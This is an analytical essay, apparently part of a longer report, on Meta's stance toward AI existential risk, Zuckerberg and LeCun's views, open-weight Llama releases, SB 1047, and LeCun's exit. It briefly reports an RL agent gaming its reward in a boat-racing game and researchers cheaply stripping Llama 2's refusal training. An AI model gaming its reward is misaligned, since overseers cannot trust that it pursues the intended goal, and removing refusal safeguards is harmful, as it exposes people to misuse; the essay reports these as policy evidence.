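Zuckerberg's skepticism first shows up at a private dinner in 2014. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had been warning people about AI. That August he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that Zuckerberg thought Musk was being alarmist and invited him to his home in Palo Alto on 19 November. Two leading researchers from Facebook's AI lab and two other Facebook executives joined them. The Facebook group tried to convince Musk that he was wrong, but he told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

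LeCun attended, and Metz names him as the source for Musk's words. Zuckerberg and Musk would not discuss the evening in detail, and Metz does not report which arguments came from Zuckerberg and which from the researchers, so it is hard to tell whether Zuckerberg invited the experts to support his own view or because he had adopted theirs. He cared enough about the question to arrange the evening, which suggests that he had a settled opinion, though if it came from LeCun, he had adopted it in under a year.

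Musk worked on AI despite his fears. Metz reports that a few weeks after the dinner, Musk called LeCun to ask for the names of leading researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

### What Zuckerberg said in public

In January 2016 Zuckerberg announced that he would build an AI assistant to help run his home. Replying to comments on his post, he wrote that some people "fear-monger" about AI, and that the danger seemed "far-fetched" and much less likely than disasters caused by disease or violence (Fortune, *Mark Zuckerberg is making his own personal AI helper*, 2016). He was comparing only how likely these dangers are. People who worry about extinction can agree that an epidemic is more likely and still think AI deserves attention, because humanity recovers from epidemics.

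Zuckerberg explained his view more fully a few weeks later, when Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, interviewed him for a German newspaper. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that he called Musk's reaction rather hysterical and argued that machines will overtake humans only if people program them to. He said computers win at chess because somebody designed them to be good at it, not because they just learned it. According to the headline, he thought people needn't worry "unless we really mess something up".

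This is close to LeCun's 2019 argument that existential threats have to be explicitly designed. But Zuckerberg's chess example was poorly timed, because on 27 January 2016 DeepMind had unveiled AlphaGo, a program that relied heavily on learning and had beaten a professional player at the board game Go. LeCun had also misjudged the technology, saying two weeks before the announcement that such a machine was unlikely to exist. AlphaGo did not refute the argument about goals, since its engineers still chose its objective, which was to win.

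Zuckerberg's exception, "unless we really mess something up," causes more trouble for the argument than AlphaGo does. Metz describes a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. It won points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Its engineers had made the ordinary mistake of rewarding something slightly different from what they wanted. If that mistake is easy to make in a simple game, Zuckerberg conceded a good deal to Musk by making the exception.

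Zuckerberg also thought the technology was immature. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI*, he said that people are nowhere near understanding how intelligence works. He explained that self-driving cars, for example, stay in their lane by recognising patterns. LeCun had given Ball a similar assessment about two years earlier, though many other AI researchers would have said the same.

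Zuckerberg's best-known exchange with Musk came in July 2017. While answering questions in a live video from his back garden, Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" and said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". According to Metz, he mainly worried that panic at such an early stage could threaten the benefits of AI, such as safer cars and better health care. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017) quotes him as saying that opponents of AI were arguing against better diagnosis for sick people, and that he did not see how anyone could do that in good conscience.

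Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." The same day, Zuckerberg posted again about the promise of AI and mentioned that a Facebook paper had won an award at a leading computer vision conference. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence Again* (2017) took the mention of the award as a hint that Zuckerberg understood the subject better than Musk had suggested. If so, Zuckerberg was using the work of LeCun's lab to defend his own authority.

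Zuckerberg's argument from medicine is serious, because people can die when a good diagnostic tool is delayed. But a program that identifies skin cancer is very different from a machine that can outthink its makers, and a government could restrict research on superintelligence without restricting the diagnostic program. His argument works only against precautions that would hold back both. Zuckerberg argues that worrying about superintelligent machines does harm, while LeCun's main argument is that such machines can be safe.

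In April 2018 Zuckerberg told Congress that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand", and said this would be a central question over the next decade. He was talking about present systems, not extinction, but the admission is hard to reconcile with his confidence in 2016 that machines do what people program them to do. Hassabis told Metz he considered both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme.

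### Three explanations

If LeCun persuaded Zuckerberg, then Zuckerberg should have been undecided or worried before December 2013 and should have used LeCun's arguments afterwards. All his known statements on the subject come after LeCun's arrival, and the one about programming resembles LeCun's reasoning. But his earlier silence is weak evidence that he was undecided or worried, because the subject had barely reached the public before 2014, when Bostrom's book and Musk's warning comparing AI to nuclear weapons appeared. Few people would have asked the head of a social network about superintelligence in 2012. The DeepMind talks also suggest that Zuckerberg was already unwilling to accept special oversight of advanced AI. In his accounts to Ball and Heikkilä, LeCun takes credit for open publication but does not claim to have changed Zuckerberg's mind about risk.

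If Zuckerberg instead chose a scientist who already agreed with him, his skepticism should predate the hiring and have influenced it. Nothing about the recruitment suggests that his views on AI risk affected his choice. Facebook consulted Bengio as well as LeCun, LeCun at first turned the company down and recommended other people, and Zuckerberg had been trying to buy a lab whose founders were worried about AI.

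Zuckerberg might have hired a skeptic without looking for one. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told a conference in March 2018 that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Etzioni was attacking an opponent at the time, and the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI were important exceptions. But if he was even roughly right, a company that hired a top researcher in 2013 without asking about extinction would probably have got someone who did not fear it. LeCun and Zuckerberg could then have agreed without either influencing the other.

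The commercial explanation is that both men's views suited Facebook. If it is right, Zuckerberg would have spoken up once fear of AI began to threaten something the company wanted. He held the dinner about three and a half months after Musk's warning, and by 2016 AI was central to the company's plans, as Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI* noted. But a commercial interest in AI did not stop Musk from calling it dangerous, or Google from accepting DeepMind's conditions. The explanation also fits almost any order of events before 2018, because Facebook's interest in AI was growing throughout. Zuckerberg's statements of 2025 and 2026 are a better test, because he made them after the company's plans had changed.

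Each of these explanations could be partly true. Most plausibly, Zuckerberg was already reluctant to accept limits on AI to guard against remote dangers, and LeCun gave him technical arguments and a famous scientist's authority for a view that also suited the business. The evidence that Zuckerberg was already reluctant is thin and comes mainly from the DeepMind episode. Emails from 2012 and 2013, or a candid recollection from Zuckerberg or Schroepfer, could still overturn this account.

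## How did dismissal of existential risk become part of Meta's case for open AI?

FAIR had been publishing its research for most of a decade by 2023, when senators and other critics began to object to the spread of Meta's Llama models. Meta then had to explain for the first time why openness would not help cause a catastrophe. LeCun said the feared catastrophe was not going to happen. Meta's executives mostly argued more narrowly that the models released so far were too weak to do great harm and that openness would make AI safer. Of these arguments, only LeCun's is a reason to keep releasing models however capable they become.

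### Why open weights require a view about risk

A company cannot recall model weights once it has published them, so before release it has to judge everything anyone might later do with the model, including with tools that do not exist yet.

Suppose a release brings ordinary benefits worth *B*. It raises the probability of a catastrophe by *a*, because somebody may misuse the model or lose control of it. It also lowers that probability by *r*, because outsiders may find faults sooner, or because no single company ends up with too much power. If the catastrophe would cost *L*, the release does more good than harm when

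*B* > (*a* − *r*) × *L*

For human extinction, *L* is so large that *B* hardly matters. If a single release causes a net increase of one in a million in the probability of extinction, the expected toll among eight billion people is 8,000 deaths. A defender of open weights therefore has to believe that *a* is practically zero or that *r* is at least about as large as *a*.

LeCun expects engineers to keep control of whatever they build, which makes *a* negligible for every future model where loss of control is concerned. The belief that today's models are too limited to help cause a disaster makes *a* small only for those models, and it has to be rechecked before each release. Neither belief is necessary to support open weights, since someone who fears extinction can still favour them if they think concentrated power is the greater danger. Fraud or biological weapons can also lead someone who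 thinks talk of extinction is nonsense to oppose a release.

### From software to models

FAIR's early releases raised none of these difficulties. In June 2023 Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the House Science Committee that open science and open-source software had powered recent progress in AI, and VentureBeat reports that PyTorch was one of his examples. But PyTorch is a toolkit, and anyone who wants to build a dangerous model with it still needs data, computing power and skill, whereas published weights provide a model that has already been trained.

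In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on tens of millions of scientific papers and other texts. Users soon got it to write confident nonsense in academic style, with invented references, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days. LeCun, who had defended the model, complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it. The critics were worried about false science rather than catastrophe. Meta left the weights available to anyone who wanted to run the model.

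In February 2023 Meta released its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access. Within days somebody posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In a letter of 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee on privacy and technology, told Zuckerberg that Meta should have expected this. They doubted that it was quite honest to call it a "leak", since Meta's chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to the company's commercial success.

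Senators Blumenthal and Hawley worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needs money, but LLaMA wrote it. They argued that a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it, whereas LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors". They also acknowledged that openness lets a larger community find and fix more faults, and that centralised expertise threatens to entrench the big technology firms. They asked Meta nine questions, including whether it had any policy on when a model is too capable to release.

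Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach", according to VentureBeat. LeCun's arguments about superintelligence would not have helped Zuckerberg much, because the senators had not mentioned it and were objecting to harm that LLaMA could already do.

### Llama 2 and Nick Clegg

Six weeks after the senators' letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta deliberately released Llama 2 to nearly everyone. The licence allowed commercial use, except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. LeCun says he pushed for this release inside the company. In its technical paper on the model, Meta reported testing whether Llama 2 could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and described the findings as marginal.

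Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, defended the release on BBC radio the next day. He said that many of the existential warnings were about models that did not exist, and that the models Meta was releasing fell far short of those and were in many ways "quite stupid". Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, compared open release to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb, which Clegg called hyperbole. He had made a similar argument in the Financial Times a week earlier, distinguishing existing chatbots from the superintelligent systems that might one day follow.

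Clegg had brought existential risk into Meta's case for openness by arguing that the danger did not yet apply. LeCun went further and claimed that superintelligent machines would be safe. Clegg may well have been right about Llama 2, which was weaker than the best closed models of the time. But Meta was trying to build more intelligent models, and his defence would no longer hold if it succeeded.

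The safeguards did not make up for this. Meta had trained the chat version of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, but later in 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that they had removed that training from one version for less than $200. A model with open weights should therefore be judged by what it can do after someone has removed its refusal training. Clegg's argument was at least about the model's abilities.

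### LeCun before the Senate

LeCun made the company's case himself on 19 September 2023, when he testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee as Meta's chief AI scientist. In his written evidence, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he said his work did not involve "developing products or policies", but he used "we" to describe what Meta believed.

He named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI and argued that openness serves both. Researchers outside the company could test a model and find weaknesses for an open community to fix, and businesses could build on models they could not afford to make themselves. He said that the most powerful systems were still "quite far" from human intelligence, noting that no domestic robot can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher as readily as a child can. The misuses he mentioned were phishing and misinformation.

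LeCun's written testimony was much milder than his usual statements. In June he had called the threat of extinction preposterous, but in the testimony he mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control. He called for common standards among governments and praised the voluntary commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House, which included testing whether models could copy themselves. He conceded that not every model "can or should be open sourced". NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* quotes him arguing at the same hearing for the "rapid and free exchange" of ideas, code and trained models, which sounds less conditional.

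His national security argument was weaker. He told the senators that by releasing current tools openly, American companies could improve on them faster than adversaries could obtain and build on them. But an adversary can download published weights on the same day as everyone else, so the argument depends on American developers putting them to use faster. They may be able to, but LeCun gave no evidence for it.

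### The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun was far more aggressive when he spoke for himself the next month, shortly before the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He told the Financial Times that some leading AI companies wanted regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to their own advantage, "under the guise of AI safety". He put their demands down to a "superiority complex" and, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, called their attitude "incredibly arrogant".

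On 29 October, LeCun named the people he meant in a reply on X to Max Tegmark, his opponent in the Munk Debate. He accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying", and said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. *Regulate Us!*, a forum thread, reproduces more of the post, in which LeCun claimed that very few of his and Tegmark's academic colleagues believed in "doomsday scenarios". He wrote that if such campaigns succeeded, a few companies would control AI, which would be a real catastrophe. DailyAI quotes him as expecting those companies to come from the American West Coast and China and to control people's "entire digital diet".

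LeCun argued both that releasing models openly added almost nothing to the risk of extinction and that it removed a serious risk of concentrated power. The second argument has a much wider appeal, because people who are unsure about superintelligence may still not want three companies to own it.

Hassabis answered two days later in a CNBC interview. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, he denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He described three kinds of risk: present harms such as deepfakes, misuse by people who get access to powerful systems, and the difficulty of controlling machines more capable than people. He wanted the discussion to begin well before such machines arrived.

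The charge is weak as an account of Hassabis's motives. He and his co-founders insisted on independent oversight when they sold DeepMind, before they had any dominant product to protect. Hassabis may have since found that his fears suit Google's interests, but he didn't invent them for Google's benefit.

Altman had already heard a similar charge from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught him at Stanford. "I respectfully disagree," he said at Cambridge University, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Sam Altman debacle reflects a wider debate over AI safety*. In November he told a business summit that today's AI did not need heavy regulation, though systems that could do the work of a whole company or country might need global supervision. Mollman (2023) reports in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* that he did not want regulators to go after start-ups or open-source models,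 or to favour OpenAI.

Amodei had been more critical of open release. On 25 July 2023, he testified to a Senate subcommittee with Bengio and Russell (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). His warning to senators that openly released frontier models were on a "very dangerous path" resurfaced three years later and brought new accusations of self-interest (Noqta, *Amodei's Open-Source AI Warning Resurfaces, Igniting an 'Incumbent Moat' Backlash*, 2026). In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, he acknowledged that a ban on open weights would protect American AI companies from competition, but said he had never asked for one. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

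Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined Meta that same month in signing an industry letter that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Neither had signed at first, and they may have had their own reasons for doing so later. Still, their signatures cast some doubt on LeCun's charge, since they were two of the three companies he had accused of wanting to regulate open AI out of existence.

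His worry about the effect of regulation is more convincing than his account of motives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff needed for a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. A rule can entrench large firms even if everyone who asked for it was sincere. But it can still be worth having if the danger is real, so the argument about capture can't replace the argument about risk. Meta also had a commercial interest in rules that left it free to release its models.

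LeCun had posted from his own account, but Meta soon helped organise support for a similar position. In December 2023 it and IBM founded the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies that promotes open AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not members. The alliance gave Meta allies with no stake in its advertising business, and it soon opposed legislation.

### California's SB 1047

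In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. According to Local News Matters (2024), the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or used more than a set amount of computing power. It required developers to test whether these models could enable mass-casualty events, attacks on public infrastructure or the creation of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers who failed to take appropriate precautions would be liable if their models caused catastrophic harm.

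Meta objected to the bill in a five-page letter on 25 June. *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) describes the letter as Meta's first public statement on state regulation of AI. Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, wrote that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" the technology. He argued that it would hold developers liable for events they could not prevent, and that companies would respond by keeping their models closed. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also quotes him objecting that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests the bill called for. Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's aim of developing the most capable models safely.

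In the passages that these outlets quote, Sherman objected to holding Meta responsible for what other people do with a model after its release, because Meta can't control how they use it. He did not dispute that a model might one day contribute to a catastrophe. Supporters of the bill could draw the opposite conclusion from that lack of control, that a developer ought to take the greatest care before release. Sherman's point about benchmarks was stronger in 2024, when methods for testing dangerous capabilities were immature. But a company that doesn't know how to test for those capabilities is also poorly placed to declare a model safe to release.

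Wiener replied that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open-source releases.

LeCun campaigned against the bill separately and with less restraint. In June he asked whether it would end California's technology industry, according to The Nation (2024). On 12 July he wrote that it would "essentially kill open source AI", in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024). In September, after Hinton endorsed a letter supporting the bill from more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their inexperience and their "wild overestimates" of how far ahead their employers were, as VentureBeat reports. LeCun's case depended on his forecast that progress would be slow and hard, whereas Meta could have made Sherman's argument about liability and testing standards even if it had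 shared Hinton's fears.

Many others opposed the bill on behalf of open source. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported the bill's goals but that it needed significant changes to avoid harming the open-source community. The AI Alliance objected that the bill would increase reliance on proprietary systems. In a letter that House Science Committee Democrats published, members of Congress favoured monitoring open-weight models for signs of danger instead of restricting them for now. Mozilla makes a web browser and EleutherAI is a small research group, so neither shared Meta's reasons for wanting to give Llama away. Someone could reach Meta's position on the bill without LeCun's skepticism or Zuckerberg's business interests.

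Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the bill in September 2024. LeCun had helped to defeat it, but Newsom did not accept his view of the risk. Newsom criticised the bill for regulating models by their size instead of by how people used them, and added that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then convened experts to propose better rules, and Wiener turned to a new bill, SB 53, which according to the California State Senate would write companies' voluntary commitments into law.

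### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg published the fullest statement of Meta's position, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", on 23 July 2024, four weeks after Sherman's letter. It accompanied the release of Llama 3.1, and Meta called the largest version the first open-source model at the frontier of the field. Much of Zuckerberg's letter is about business. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced many commercial rivals, and complained about Apple's restrictions on iPhone apps. Time notes that critics rejected the term "open source" for Llama because its licence restricts some uses.

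In the passage on safety, he divided the possible harms of AI into unintentional and intentional. Unintentional harm is harm that the people running a system did not want, and his examples ranged from bad medical advice to systems that copy themselves or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment. Intentional harm occurs when somebody uses a model to hurt people. Transformer interprets unintentional harm as including loss of control, and his examples plainly support that reading.

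He wrote that unintentional harm "covers the majority of concerns people have around AI", a remark that Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* quotes. He included most of the catastrophic scenarios in this category and called them science fiction. He offered transparency as the answer to all these concerns, arguing that many people can examine an open system and that open-source software has historically been more secure for that reason.

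The comparison with software is of limited help, because a programmer can read the source code of Linux and find the faulty line, but nobody can read a model's billions of numbers and see what it will do. Access to the weights does let independent researchers run experiments that a closed system would not allow, which is a real benefit. But a fault in a model is harder to repair once people have copied it. Linux users install a security fix because the fault threatens them, whereas someone who finds a model's dangerous behaviour useful has no reason to install a fix. If a fault could lead to loss of control, people need to find it before the release. Zuckerberg's method would work well for bad medical advice, but he grouped loss of control with such problems and so avoided having to explain how the method would work for it.

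To assess the risk of intentional harm, he proposed comparing a model with what a person could already find through a search engine. That baseline is reasonable for a single release, but once Meta publishes a model, it becomes part of what people can already get. The next model then looks harmless if it adds only a little. Ten releases could each pass this test and together give people far more help in causing harm than a search engine does.

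Zuckerberg then conceded that individuals might one day use AI to devise entirely new kinds of harm. He argued that a balance of power would address this, because if everybody has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold criminals in check. His example was Meta's own social networks, where its AI systems catch those of less sophisticated attackers. This passage is the closest in the letter to LeCun, who had used the same reasoning and the same example in his interview with The Hub a year earlier.

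Amodei made the main objection to this argument in his 2026 statement, where he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model could help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. More computing power would help design a vaccine but would do much less to speed up making and distributing it. On a social network, by contrast, Meta controls all access and can delete the harmful content it detects. Amodei sells access to closed models, so he has a financial interest in the question too, but he accepted that testing should settle it.

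Zuckerberg also had to address the concern that open models would help hostile states. LeCun had told the Senate that America would improve its models faster than adversaries could get hold of them. Zuckerberg instead assumed that adversaries would steal even closed models, because they were good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive. If so, closing the models would mainly deprive start-ups and universities. The argument has some force, but it also implies that AI companies should protect their secrets much better, which is pointless if they publish the weights.

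He differed from LeCun most in leaving out LeCun's main reasons for thinking superintelligence safe: that intelligence has no link with the wish to dominate, that engineers could hard-wire guardrails into a machine, and that language models were a dead end. In the letter, which launched a language model, he argued only that open AI should be safer than closed AI.

The letter does contain a mild charge of regulatory capture. Zuckerberg noted that closed providers make their money by selling access to models and said that several of them lobbied governments against open source. He could have taken this from LeCun or from others, such as Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and longtime member of Meta's board. Platformer reports that Andreessen was also warning that regulation would create a tiny cartel of AI companies. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had attacked SB 1047 in an open letter that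 summer for threatening to "stifle open-source AI", according to Fortune (2024).

Zuckerberg did not name in the letter any capability that would make Meta keep a model closed, although Blumenthal and Hawley had asked about this a year earlier. He had been more cautious in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed so much that doing so became irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). This did not contradict his earlier case for openness, because he had never promised to release every model.

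## Why did LeCun lose influence at Meta and leave?

LeCun lost influence gradually, as Meta moved people, computing power and authority from his research lab to the teams that built language models for its products. He left after Zuckerberg put the lab and those teams under Alexandr Wang in 2025. By his own account, the quarrel was about which technology to build and who could tell researchers what to do, and he has not given the danger of AI as a reason.

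### How FAIR lost the language models

FAIR's position was weakening before ChatGPT appeared. In 2022 Meta moved it into Reality Labs, the division for virtual and augmented reality, and many researchers left. The first Llama model brought the lab renewed attention in February 2023, as Goldman (2025) describes in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*. But within six months, more than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors had left, after a fight over computing resources with another Meta research team that was building a rival model. Two of them later founded the French company Mistral AI.

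Meta had set up GenAI, a group separate from FAIR, to build generative AI for its products. LeCun says GenAI made every Llama after the first, while Goldman credits FAIR with Llama 2 as well. By Llama 3, FAIR had little involvement. In January 2024 Meta combined FAIR and GenAI into a single group, which a former FAIR leader called a "blow".

Many of the seven former employees who spoke to Goldman said that open-ended research had been declining for years and that FAIR got less computing power than the product teams. Meta would not comment on how it divided its computing power. People who have left a lab may well judge it more harshly than those who stayed, but Bloomberg later reported that LeCun himself had trouble getting resources for his projects, according to Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*.

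Not all the former employees thought this was a mistake. Erik Meijer, an engineer whose team Meta had laid off in 2022, said it would be "great" if FAIR disappeared, because companies should leave fundamental research to universities and keep their labs close to their products. Google had also merged its two AI research organisations and turned them towards its Gemini models. FAIR's decline therefore partly reflected an industry-wide change that would probably have happened even under a less outspoken chief scientist.

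### Llama 4

On 1 April 2025 Joelle Pineau, who had run FAIR since 2023, announced that she would leave at the end of May. The Associated Press called her the face of Meta's open approach to AI. She named no successor, and LeCun took charge of the lab temporarily, seven years after he stopped running it.

Meta released Llama 4 that weekend. Outside researchers complained that the company had rushed it, that it lagged behind open models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek and that its published test scores looked inflated. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

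If one version of a model scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, and another scores the reverse, a table that lists the better result for each test shows 80 and 80, though neither version does that well at both. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led GenAI, had blamed differences between cloud services for outsiders' trouble reproducing Meta's results. That could explain why the same model does worse on other people's computers, but it doesn't address the charge that Meta tested several models and presented the results as one model's. LeCun had not worked on Llama 4 and was free to criticise it by then, so he is not a neutral witness. Still, his charge is specific, and critics had made much the same one within days of the release.

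Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has given the company's most detailed explanation of why the model itself disappointed. He said in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that Meta had put every idea it had into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". Unlike other labs, it no longer had people exploring new methods for the models after next. It fell behind on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, and on "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a large model for each piece of text. Bosworth admitted that Meta had not paid enough attention.

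Like Bosworth, LeCun says that Meta neglected exploration. He told the Financial Times that his side had many new ideas and "really cool stuff", but that the product teams chose what was safe and proven, and that a company that does this falls behind. However, the work Bosworth said was missing was on improving language models, and LeCun was telling young researchers to "absolutely not work on LLMs". If Meta had followed LeCun's advice more closely, it might have had a stronger research programme and still lacked what Llama 4 needed.

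FAIR did not regain its influence when GenAI, the group that had displaced it, failed. LeCun said Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined GenAI. According to Bosworth, Zuckerberg stopped treating AI as one of several bets and began treating it as the foundation of the company, and he personally saw to the hiring and the computing power. He chose people from outside Meta to lead the AI work.

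For a few weeks it looked as though FAIR might benefit anyway. In April LeCun told Goldman that this was "more like a new beginning", because a separate product group left FAIR free to work on what he calls advanced machine intelligence (AMI), systems that understand the physical world and can plan. Meta said that its strategy and plans would not change. It then replaced Pineau with Rob Fergus, who had helped LeCun start the lab and had since spent five years at Google DeepMind (Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*). The hire suggests that Meta had not yet decided to close FAIR. But Zuckerberg reorganised all of Meta's AI work less than three months after the company's assurance.

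### Under Alexandr Wang

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. In a memo of 30 June, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) and made Wang its head. He called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation" and wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight". MSL combined all the existing AI teams, including FAIR, with a new lab to build the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, joined to lead MSL with Wang and run AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg also listed 11 researchers he had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Goldman pointed out at the time that Wang is not a computer scientist and that Meta's many AI researchers might not take well to him.

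LeCun had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, but now reported to Wang, according to Fortune (2025). In late July, Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had come from OpenAI the month before, chief scientist of MSL. LeCun would remain chief scientist of FAIR, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025).

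LeCun had never had formal power over Llama, but he lost his standing as the company's leading scientist. Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and was an expert in the kind of system that LeCun believed would not lead to superintelligence. In August Wang divided MSL into four groups: TBD Lab, which he ran himself and which trains the largest models; FAIR; Friedman's product group; and an infrastructure team. FAIR was now one of several research groups and did not build the new models.

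In the Financial Times interview, LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced". He said Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know, but had no experience of research or of what attracts and repels researchers. About the reporting line, he said, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." Bosworth has taken Wang's side, telling Kantrowitz that he had loved working with Wang and learned a lot from him.

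The change in 2025 mattered because LeCun's new manager was responsible for the rival approach and needed the same computing power for it. LeCun's complaint is partly about status, and a company is entitled to tell its employees what to work on. But for much of his 12 years at Facebook, he had worked under managers who were not his equals as scientists. They had largely left him alone, and he thanked several of them by name when he left.

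### Papers and jobs

LeCun says he took the job in 2013 on condition that the lab could publish its results. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta had begun requiring an additional review of FAIR's papers before publication, which upset some of the researchers. The review was not a ban, and a company competing at the frontier has good reason to check what it gives away. Meta also needed openness less to attract researchers, because by 2025 it was recruiting from rivals with pay offers that press reports put as high as $100 million. LeCun told the Financial Times that the future would show whether those offers were a good idea.

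Later that month Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab. Wang told employees that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. LeCun had held no management post from which he could have protected the researchers who lost their jobs.

Reports that LeCun planned to leave appeared on 11 November, and he confirmed them a week later. He thanked Zuckerberg, Bosworth, Cox and Schroepfer for supporting FAIR and his AMI programme, and said the work would have more impact at an independent company because many of its uses lay outside Meta's business (Engadget). Two months later he said that staying had become "politically difficult". The later account is probably closer to how he felt, since people often speak more freely after leaving an employer. He may also have been careful in November because his new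 company hoped to work with Meta.

### Did the danger of AI play any part?

LeCun and Meta's new leaders don't appear to have fallen out over catastrophic risk. He would probably have said so if they had, since he enjoys arguing about the subject and had accused the heads of three rival companies by name of spreading fear for commercial gain. In the Financial Times interview, as The Decoder reports it, he complained instead about fudged benchmarks, timid product teams, a boss without research experience and recruits who were "completely LLM-pilled". His farewell statement doesn't mention risk either.

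LeCun said that some people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", would have liked him to stop saying that language models are a dead end for superintelligence. That is understandable, since Meta was paying enormous sums to hire people on the opposite assumption while its own chief scientist was publicly saying it was wrong. His view that superintelligent machines would be safe did not embarrass Meta in the same way, because the company had just promised to build them.

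Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) also treats a disagreement about the future of AI as central to the quarrel, but argues that LeCun was fighting over the wrong question. It says that his doubts about scaling up language models are "more or less consensus", that the word "superintelligence" in the division's name is marketing, and that Meta has to be good at language models because every large technology company does. The last point is persuasive, since Meta would have needed a good LLM for its assistant even if it had accepted everything LeCun says about their limits. The claim of a consensus is hard to reconcile with LeCun's own complaint that Meta's new recruits were all convinced of the opposite.

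Zuckerberg and LeCun also had different timetables. After Llama 4, Zuckerberg wanted competitive models and products quickly. LeCun expected early "baby" versions of his own systems within about a year and full-scale ones a few years after that, and he acknowledged that there might be an obstacle nobody had yet seen. That schedule was reasonable for research but of little use to a company that had just fallen behind. Zuckerberg could afford to fund both, and for a time he did. But as competition grew, each researcher and chip he gave to world models was one fewer for the models he needed immediately.

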